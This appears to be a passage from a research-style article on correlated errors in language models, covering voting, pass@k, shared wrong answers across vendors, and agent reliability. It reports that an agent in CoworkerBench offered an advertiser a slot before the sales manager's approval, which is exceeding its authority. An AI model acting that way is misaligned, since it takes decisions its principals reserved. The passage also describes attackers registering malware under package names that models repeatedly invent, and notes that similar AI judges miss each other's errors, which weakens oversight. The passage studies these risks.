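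Mixing languages helped most, but it requires an operator to give each copy a different language, so the variation comes from outside the model, as it does with a random number in the prompt. As Xu and Zhang increased the number of runs from 1 to 200, new kinds of answers appeared more slowly, but this slowdown came later with mixed languages than with any single language they tested. Higher temperatures also helped, though mixed languages at T = 1 gave about as many different answers as English at T = 2.

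Xu and Zhang also used multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Answering these is closer to making a decision than writing an open-ended answer is. They scored the spread of choices from 0, when all the answers are the same, to 100, when they are evenly divided. Qwen3-8B scored 40 when thinking in English at a temperature of 0.6 and 39 at a temperature of 1, but 59 with mixed languages. Across four models, the higher temperature changed the score by −1 to +8 points, while mixing languages added 10 to 21. They did not compare these scores with people's answers, so a higher score means more variety but not necessarily a more human range of views.

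### Fifteen things to say about a river

The time metaphors show most directly that answers vary more in what they say about time than in what they compare it to. Schaeffer and colleagues labeled both the metaphor in each answer and the point it made, for instance that no moment can be kept. Among the 750 newer answers, those that compared time to a river made 49 different points, with as much variety as about 15 equally common ones. The metaphors in answers that committed to one had only as much variety as 1.9 equally common metaphors. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the labels for points were finer than those for metaphors and the answers came from 15 models, but the difference is large.

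Rewording the request also affected some measures of variety more than others. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one embedding-based measure of variety within each model rose by 66%. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could have been due to chance.

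Sampling therefore changes wording and supporting detail much more often than it changes the main idea. The main idea does sometimes change, as it did in the programs and character names, but both varied much less than in the human comparison.

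## Whether repeated attempts make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes matter because people often run a model several times so that some attempts can correct the others. A shared metaphor, such as two copies both comparing time to a river, does little harm.

Sampling several answers and taking the most common one, called *self-consistency* or majority voting, can improve accuracy considerably. In an early test described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM model solved 56.5% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A vote among 40 sampled answers raised this to 74.4%.

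Repetition helps even more when a program can check the answers and pick a correct one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reanalyzed published records of Meta's Llama 3 8B attempting each problem up to 10,000 times. On competition mathematics, a single attempt was right 27% of the time, but the model solved 98% of the problems at least once.

### At least one success

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, all k separate attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. So pass@k, the chance of at least one success, is:

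pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of success, five attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success. Each extra attempt reduces the chance that every attempt fails by 60%.

Real problems differ in difficulty, so p varies. As *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out, pass@k for a whole test is the average over its problems:

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

The first few attempts solve most of the easy problems. The problems that remain are increasingly hard, so each further attempt solves fewer of them.

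The table compares two imaginary models that are each right 60% of the time on average. One has a 60% chance of answering any problem correctly. The other has an 80% chance on two thirds of the problems and a 20% chance on the rest. Each problem has only two possible answers.

| Attempts | At least one right, same p | At least one right, varying p | Majority right, same p | Majority right, varying p |
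|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 68% | 65% |
| 11 | practically 100% | 97% | 75% | 66% |
| 101 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 98% | 67% |

When p varies across problems, pass@k still approaches 100%, but more slowly. Majority-vote accuracy levels off at 67% because the majority is nearly always wrong on a third of the problems.

The hardest problems determine how slowly pass@k rises. After k attempts, most of the unsolved problems are those with a per-attempt success rate p below about 1/k. If the share of problems with p below some small x is proportional to x^α, the unsolved share falls roughly as k^(−α). With α = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that the average failure rate across problems follows such a power law if and only if the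 lowest success rates are distributed this way, even though the chance of failing all k attempts on any one problem falls exponentially with k.

In Bay and Yearick's data, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, depending on the model and test. By the formula for the effective number of copies, 10,000 attempts at one problem are equivalent to about two independent attempts.

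Almost all of that correlation comes from differences between problems, since running the model again on the same problem gives a new draw from the same p. When Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions of a smaller Llama model, its success rate on a given problem varied little more than chance would produce. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found similar stability in Qwen3-8B. It split 50 answers to each question into two random halves, and the shares of right answers in the two halves had a rank correlation of at least 0.85 on all six tests.

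### Where voting levels off

When a problem has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote with less than half the votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers. With enough votes, though, the winner is the answer the model is most likely to give, even if it is wrong.

Bay and Yearick sampled 256 answers from Llama 3.2 1B to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but a vote among the answers was right on 45%. The vote's accuracy had levelled off by about 64 answers. At least one answer was right on 88% of the problems.

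These results, together with those for two larger models on GSM8K, divide the errors of a single attempt into three parts, shown here as percentages of all problems:

| Model and test | Wrong on one attempt | Removed by a vote | Right answer appears but loses the vote | Right answer never appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, MATH-500 | 73 | 18 | 43 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 23 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
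| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Right answers that lose the vote are useful only to someone who can check them. A test suite can often check a program, but most decisions that people give to language models have no comparable test.

On a problem whose most common answer is wrong, more votes make the right answer less likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured the effect of 64 votes on small models. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of hard science questions for one model and 66% for another. These losses lower overall accuracy less than the percentages might suggest. If a single attempt is right 10% of the time, voting can lower accuracy on that question by at most ten percentage points, but it can raise accuracy by much more on a question the model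 usually gets right.

Those small models, like PaLM and Llama 3, are well behind current ones. Althoubi tested somewhat newer open models from the Qwen, Olmo and Gemma families, with eight answers per problem. On MATH-500, voting improved accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the models that reasoned before answering and 3.5 points for the others. Voting removed about a quarter of each group's errors, so the gain was smaller for the reasoning models because they made fewer errors. On four other tests, it removed 16% of the reasoning models' errors and 9% of the other models' errors.

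Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights, which allowed a more direct comparison. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, the rate was 30% without reasoning and 49% with it. On the science questions, which had four options, the rate rose from 61% to 74%. If the wrong answers had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, 33% would have matched.

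The rate went up with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the evidence is mainly that all ten were in the same direction. Reasoning also changed which problems the model got wrong, but the rate still went up when Althoubi compared only problems that the model had failed at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it.

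Reasoning also reduced the number of errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. But when two copies that reason are wrong on the same problem, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer than two copies that don't reason.

Weighting the votes by signs of the model's confidence didn't help. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of method, test and model, and none was significantly better than a plain vote.

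### The same wrong answer fifteen times

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that do not vary across samples. They recorded a model's answer at temperature 0, then drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others had the same meaning as the first, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

This is a strict test. A wrong answer that the model gives 95% of the time would pass only 46% of the time, and one that it gives 80% of the time would pass less than 4% of the time. The low temperature makes the test somewhat easier to pass because it makes the answers less varied.

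Nine models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights, answered trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

Self-consistent errors were also hard to detect. One common method treats an answer as suspect if the sampled answers differ in meaning. With Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, it ranked an inconsistent error as more suspect than a right answer 88% of the time. It did the same for self-consistent errors only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. This is almost true by definition, since these errors were selected for their lack of variation. But a classifier that used the model's internal calculations also did worse on self-consistent errors, with its score falling from 91% to 73%.

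Tan and colleagues don't know what causes these errors, but they suggest that common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training may be responsible. In the one pair of models for which the paper gives a figure, the other model made few of the same errors.

### Invented names that come back

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If copies of a model repeatedly invent the same name, an attacker can find it by running one copy, publish harmful code under that name, and wait for another copy to recommend it to someone else.

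Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. When the researchers repeated prompts ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared in all ten runs and 58% appeared more than once.

These results imply that p, the chance that a name appears in a given run, varies greatly from name to name. If p were 92% for every name, 43% of the names would appear in all ten runs, but almost none would appear once or not at all. In fact, 42% appeared once or not at all. The model therefore produced some invented names almost every time it was given the prompt, and others only when the sampling took an unusual turn.

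Another way to separate the two is to turn sampling off. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) did this with eight models, several of them small. With ordinary sampling, 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. When the models always took the most likely token, the rate was 19.3%, so most of the problem remained without random sampling.

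In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the original prompts with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that they still invented packages, at rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results can't show how often the same names recur when a prompt is repeated. About 1% of the invented names were registered within six months, at least one with malware.

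A newer paper, *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models repeat the names they invent for skills, which are files of instructions that AI agents can download and follow. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could search the web and was instructed to, gave its most frequent invented name for a prompt in an average of 7.8 out of ten runs. The average is bound to be fairly high because it counts only the most frequent name for each prompt, but an attacker would choose that name too.

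### Agents that sometimes succeed

Because an agent takes many steps, chance has more opportunities to affect the result. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes differences between runs to randomness during execution, unclear instructions and variation in the agent's behavior. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes reaching the same outcome from taking the same steps, since two runs can reach the same outcome through different steps.

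In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), agents spend a simulated working day in an office where another language model plays their colleagues. The tasks are technically easy, but the agent has to know, for instance, whose approval it needs. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted 100 tasks three times each. It succeeded in 68.2% of runs, solving 84.0% of the tasks at least once and 50.0% every time.

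With the same 68.2% chance of success on every task, the agent would have solved 97% of them at least once and only 32% every time. The two actual percentages are closer together because some tasks were reliably easy for this agent and others reliably hard. They imply a correlation of about 0.5 between two runs of the same task, similar to the Llama models' correlation on mathematics, although the agent is far more capable and the work is completely different.

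Even so, the outcome varied between runs on 34% of the tasks. In one, the agent was a television station's programming director, and a network broadcast displaced an advertiser's show. The agent did everything right in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed, and in one of those it then tried to withdraw the offer. A second attempt after a failed run could have avoided the mistake or repeated it.

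This variation comes partly from the agent's own sampling and partly from the model that played the colleagues and graded the work. That model also ran at T = 1, so two runs could differ even if the agent started the same way.

The variation is concentrated in particular tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks five times. Single runs passed 19.3% of the time, and all five runs passed 13.8% of the time. If every task had the same 19.3% chance of passing on each run, five passes in a row would have occurred less than once in 3,000 sequences. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, 12 passed every time.

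The share of tasks with varying scores ranged from 18% for the steadiest model to 46% for Claude Sonnet. In an earlier round of tests with the same Claude configuration, the share was 25%, so the amount of variation is hard to measure precisely.

### Easy questions, repeated and reworded

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 136 groups of four questions, and each group repeats the same task with slightly different wording, names or pictures. Each model answered every question six times.

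The published results also show how likely a first failure was to be followed by three more. This probability is the chance that all four attempts fail divided by the chance that one fails. The last column below gives this probability, calculated from rounded percentages. "Effort" is the amount of reasoning the operator allows.

| Model | One attempt right | At least one of four right | All four right | After one failure, the next three also fail |
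|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low effort | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest effort | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | about 95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low effort | 90.9% | 95.6% | 84.4% | 48% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low effort | 79.3% | 86.4% | 71.4% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, highest effort | 91.7% | 94.5% | 89.2% | 66% |

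If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures at its highest effort had been spread randomly across all the questions, three more failures would have followed a first failure in only about 1 in 100,000 cases.

More reasoning made Astra right more often on a single attempt but didn't change the share of questions it could answer at least once in four attempts. It removed almost exactly the errors that another attempt could have corrected. Gemini 4 Carbon shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 5.5 doesn't show it, because its occasional and persistent failures fell by about the same proportion.

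The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on one attempt. Their average falls to 86% under the paper's strictest measure, which requires four right answers to each of the four questions in a group. Repetition accounts for little of that drop:

| Requirement | Average of the five best models |
|---|---|
| One right answer to one question | 96.9% |
| Four right answers to the same question | 95.5% |
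| Four right answers to each of four similar questions | 85.8% |

If the models had the same 96.9% chance of getting each question right, they would have answered a question correctly four times in a row only 88% of the time. The real figure is higher because most of the failures came from a few questions that the models got wrong repeatedly.

A new copy given the same prompt tended to repeat a failure, but a model's failure on one version of a question had little bearing on whether it answered a slightly different version correctly. If success on each question in a group had been independent of success on the others, the last figure would have been about 83%, close to the actual 85.8%. A model that failed one version usually answered the other three correctly every time, although different models often failed on the same version.

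This suggests that operators could make errors less correlated by giving each copy a different wording. The experiment doesn't test that directly, because some of the changes also altered the right answer, so the four answers couldn't be combined in a vote.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the failure rates would be too high for everyday questions. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and more reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes. A vote among copies can correct many of the occasional failures, because the right answer is often still the most common one. On questions a model always failed, more copies would mostly add wrong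 answers.

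## Whether models from different vendors err independently

Copies of one model share their weights, which might be enough to explain why they repeat each other's mistakes. Models from different companies have different weights as well as separate random draws, so their errors are much more likely to be independent.

Long before language models existed, software engineers tried a similar idea called N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification and a computer takes a majority vote among the programs' outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 test by Knight and Leveson, which found that separately written programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than independence would predict. A small number of fault types caused most of the shared failures. Programmers with similar training tend to misread a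 specification in the same way.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in more than 350 language models. They used published answers from two leaderboards. Questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard had four options, while most on Hugging Face's had ten. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

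| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, when both are wrong | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance level is the agreement expected from models that pick among the wrong options at random. On HELM, with three wrong options, it is one in three. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded its chance level, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

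But a good exam question usually has one wrong option more tempting than the rest. If three quarters of all wrong answers went to that option and the others were split evenly between the remaining two, two unrelated models that both answered wrongly would choose the same wrong option 59% of the time (0.75² + 2 × 0.125²). The 60% on HELM is therefore weaker evidence of a link between the models themselves than the comparison with 33% suggests.

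Comparisons between pairs of models are more informative, because all the pairs answered the same questions. On HELM, sharing a company raised the agreement rate by 2.2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, it added 6.6 points, and sharing a basic network design added another 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even when different companies made them. Kim and colleagues estimate that two HELM models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models did. The corresponding estimate for Hugging Face was 5 points.

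More accurate models may be converging on the same misconceptions. Or they may get fewer and harder questions wrong, and those questions may have the most tempting wrong options. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Some models from different vendors made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both missed about 22% of the HELM questions, and on those they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that vendor names are weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base models, and test against the same benchmarks.

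Models also tend to make the same mistakes on other tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong option. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question.

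### A score that allows for accuracy

Two very accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similarity score that removes this effect, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It compares the probabilities that the models give to every option, rather than their final choices.

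Suppose the models give option o the probabilities p(o) and q(o). If each model drew an answer from its own probabilities, their chance of matching would be:

observed agreement = average over the questions of Σ p(o)·q(o)

For two copies of one model, p and q are the same and this is the ordinary agreement rate. The score compares it with the agreement expected from two unrelated models. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a and b, and every question has n options, then:

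expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n − 1)

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

With four options and two models that are each right 70% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03, or 52%. If the models agree 76% of the time, their similarity is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both tests. Because they left out pairs from the same developer, the trend is unlikely to merely reflect companies building new models from their old ones.

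The researchers also checked whether difficult questions could explain the trend. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues concluded that difficulty wasn't an important cause. This check tested why similarity rises with accuracy. It doesn't show how much of the similarity itself comes from difficulty, because the formula for expected agreement assumes that a model is equally likely to be right on every question.

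Similarity also affects how models grade each other, since a judge is likely to accept a mistake it would make itself. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy.

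### Twenty models and sixty resumes

Kim and colleagues also tested a task closer to a real decision. Twenty models from five companies rated how well 60 resumes fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. A model's error was the difference between its rating and the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The correlation was only 0.02 higher if the models came from the same company, a difference that could be due to chance.

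The 0.65 is probably too high as a measure of the models' own shared errors. The researchers subtracted the same human rating from both models' ratings, so any quirk in the human rating counts as an error that the two models share.

Kim and colleagues' simulation of a job market avoids this problem because it uses only the models' rankings. Each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every employer uses the same model, they all interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview anywhere. If 20 employers rank applicants at random, only 0.3% get none (0.75²⁰). When the 20 employers used a variety of models, about 20% got none. That is much lower than with a single model, but far higher than if the decisions were independent. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, in which case rejecting them was not an error.

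In another version of the simulation, each employer could hire only one person and each applicant could accept only one job. Employers were least likely to hire the best applicants when they all used the same model. They did best with the newest model from each vendor because those models were more accurate, even though they were also more correlated with one another than randomly selected models. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the employers used one model, since the applicants it favored had more offers to choose from.

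In *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), Gorecki and Hardt reached a milder conclusion about exclusion. They compared 50 models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but rarely all rejected the same person. Rewording the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat. The rate of universal rejection depends partly on how selective each decision is. Universal rejection is much more likely when each employer turns away three quarters of applicants, as in Kim and colleagues' study, than when most people pass.

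### Questions that every model gets wrong

An operator who can use many models may care less about any one pair of models than about the questions they all get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of such questions the co-failure rate, β.

A majority vote or a router (a program that chooses one model for each question) can only return an answer that at least one model gave. If β is the fraction of questions that no model answers correctly, neither method can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. This limit doesn't apply to a system that writes a new answer after reading the models' attempts.

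Researchers usually report the average pairwise correlation ρ instead, but Chen proves that ρ can't determine β in a pool of three or more models. A small example shows why. Two pools of three models each answer four questions:

| Question | Models that err in pool A | Models that err in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both pools, every model is wrong on half the questions and every pair is wrong together on exactly one question in four, as expected if their errors were independent. ρ is therefore zero for every pair, but β is zero in pool A and 25% in pool B, a difference that pairwise comparisons can't detect.

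A low β doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote, either. In pool A, at least one model is right on every question, but two of the three are wrong on questions 2, 3 and 4. If the two wrong models give the same answer on each of those questions, the vote is right only 25% of the time. In pool B, the vote is right 75% of the time, the maximum possible given its β.

Chen measured β, the share of questions that every model fails, for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the competition problems in MATH-500, all 67 models failed the same 17 of the 330 questions with a complete set of answers, a β of 0.052. The best single model answered 83.6% of the questions correctly, and no vote or router could have exceeded 94.8%.

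Chen tested whether correlations between pairs could account for this, using a statistical model in which one hidden factor makes some questions harder than others for all 67 language models. When fitted to the average pairwise correlation, the statistical model predicted a β of 0.021. A version with a separate correlation for each pair predicted 0.023. The language models all failed together more than twice as often as either version predicted. An earlier version of the analysis had found a 32-fold gap, but Chen traced most of that to using the wrong type of correlation.

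The result is based on only 17 questions. Chen's 95% confidence interval for β runs from 0.030 to 0.081, which is above both predictions. The interval accounts for chance variation in which questions were on the test, but not for mistakes in the answer key. Such a mistake would also make every model appear to fail, and a few of them among 17 questions would matter a lot.

Chen found a similar pattern on other tests where models had to produce their own answers, but not on multiple-choice science questions.

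| Test | Questions that every model got wrong | β |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0.052 |
| MATH-Hard, more difficult problems of the same kind | 13 of 298 | 0.044 |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | 0.079 |
| GPQA Diamond science questions, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0 |
| GPQA Diamond science questions, no options given | 10 of 79 | 0.127 |

The last two rows come from the same set of graduate-level science questions. When Chen removed the answer options, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and there were now questions that no model could answer.

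Guessing explains much of the difference between the multiple-choice and free-response results. If all 52 models in the multiple-choice test guessed at random among four options, they would all be wrong only about once in three million questions. A β of zero on such a test therefore doesn't show that different models know different things. A weakness of the free-response figure is that five language models graded the answers, although they mostly agreed with one another.

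### Difficult questions or shared blind spots

Jo and colleagues object to how researchers decide that models agree too much to be independent. That decision requires a null model, the statistical assumption about how often independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues assumed that all wrong options were equally attractive. Goel and colleagues accounted for each model's overall accuracy but not for differences in difficulty between questions.

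Suppose models X and Y, from different vendors, each answer two questions many times, with separate random draws. Each gets question 1 right 90% of the time and question 2 right 10% of the time, so both are 50% accurate overall.

Suppose two models attempt an easy question and a hard question equally often, and each model independently answers the easy one correctly 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. They agree on 82% of attempts at either question (0.9² + 0.1²). A null model based only on their overall accuracy of 50% predicts that they will both be right 25% of the time and both be wrong 25% of the time, so their agreement is 32 percentage points higher than predicted. A null model that accounts for the difficulty of each question predicts 82% agreement, so under that model they count as independent.

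Jo and colleagues allow for difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that model j gets question i right is:

P(right) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ is how strongly the question separates able models from weak ones. The function Φ turns any number into a probability. Two models with θ = 0 each have a 90% chance of correctly answering a question with d = 1.28, and a 10% chance if d = −1.28. After fitting these parameters, researchers count any remaining correlation as excess.

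When Jo and colleagues applied the method to the same two leaderboards, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. They fitted a separate d for every answer option, so the method can also account for wrong options that most models choose.

The method estimates each question's difficulty from the same models whose independence is in doubt. If all the models share a weakness, the method attributes the resulting errors to the difficulty of the questions, so this result does not show that the models err independently.

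In the example, suppose two more models join the pool, and each gets question 1 right 10% of the time and question 2 right 90% of the time. Both questions now have an average success rate of 50% across the pool, so they look equally hard. If difficulty means this average, X and Y should agree 50% of the time, and the 32-point excess returns even though X and Y haven't changed. The new models' results show that question 2 was difficult only for models like X and Y.

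The same thing happened in Jo and colleagues' experiments. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models on HELM, the models seemed almost uncorrelated. As they added models from other companies, the correlation among OpenAI's became visible. They repeated the test with 40 simple programs, all of one type, that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. These programs also looked independent until they added other types.

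Jo and colleagues leave the question open for HELM because its models may be too alike for shared behavior to show. They find clearer evidence of shared behavior on Hugging Face, where the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than any difference in skills.

One way to avoid this problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* did this with reading questions that 100 people had each answered, treating questions on which people disagreed as difficult. If difficulty had been the only reason the nine models tended to err together, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 72% of the time. Difficulty accounted for only 7% of the gap between the vote's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve, or 13.5% with a finer measure.

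This is good evidence that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, at least for that task. It isn't conclusive, because different questions may be difficult for people and for models. But a question that is easy for people and hard for every language model is a fair example of a shared blind spot.

Someone who only cares whether systems fail together can ignore most of this dispute and look at the raw rate of joint failure. X and Y are both wrong on 1% of attempts at question 1 and 81% of attempts at question 2. The average is 41% under any choice of null model, compared with the 25% expected if errors were independent across all attempts. If every vendor's model misreads tonight's price notice, the grid operator has the same overload whether the notice was confusing or the models share a blind spot. The formula for the effective number of copies doesn't separate these two causes either,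 because differences in difficulty count as correlation in it.

The best remedy depends on the cause. If question 2 is hard for every available model, changing vendors won't help, and the operator would do better to write clearer notices. If it is hard only for models like X and Y, pairing X with one of the newcomers reduces joint failures from 41% to 9%.

### How much mixing vendors helps

Different models make more varied mistakes than copies of one model. Chen compared repeated samples from the best model with answers from six different models of similar accuracy on a hard multiple-choice test. The errors had a correlation of 0.80 among the samples and 0.42 among the models. By the formula for the effective number of copies, three samples from one model are worth 1.15 independent answers, and three different models are worth 1.63. Even an unlimited number of samples would be worth only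 1.25, and an unlimited number of different models only 2.4.

The gain in accuracy was smaller than one might expect from those correlations. Across 60 ways of dividing the data, a vote among three different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three samples. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

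These gains also depended on the models being about equally good. Chen formed every trio from a pool of 15 models of varying quality. On the hard test, a trio's majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Similarly, on the Colombian law test, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the models was right.

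A router could in principle capture more of that knowledge, but it has to identify which model to trust on each question. Chen tried four routers on a set of easier tests. The best router captured about 9% of the possible gain, which could be chance, and another did much worse than always using the best single model.

Choosing models from different companies is an unreliable way to get independent errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, errors had a correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 changed the panel's effective number of independent votes only from 2.18 to 2.17. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

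Lower correlation can also come at the price of lower accuracy. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to analyze pairs of models that check the same factual claims. The danger is that both models accept a false claim, because nobody then has a reason to recheck it. In 15 open models from five families, pairing models across families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26.

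Suppose each model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims. Both accept 9.8% of them if ρ = 0.36, and 8.2% if ρ = 0.26. If the partner from the other family wrongly accepts 25% instead of 20%, the 8.2% rises to 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit of the lower ρ.

The measured benefit of mixing model families was also small. Gorbett and colleagues judged each claim with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal calculations. With one type of probe, both members of a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families slightly increased shared errors. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different families.

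Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An operator gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

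Mixing models appears to help more in programming, though failures are still far from independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested N-version programming with twelve models and 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have produced, compared with less than 30% when all the programs came from one model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. The researchers also read the faulty programs and found that those that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault.

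Even partial independence can be useful. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which voting among three programs written by AI agents cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131.

An operator might do better by measuring how models differ than by counting vendors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers to 100 open-ended requests from 38 models by 20 providers. They tested how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together, because answers with a similar structure compress better as a pair. They adjusted for length and for how often each character appeared, so the measure mainly reflects how the models arrange their text.

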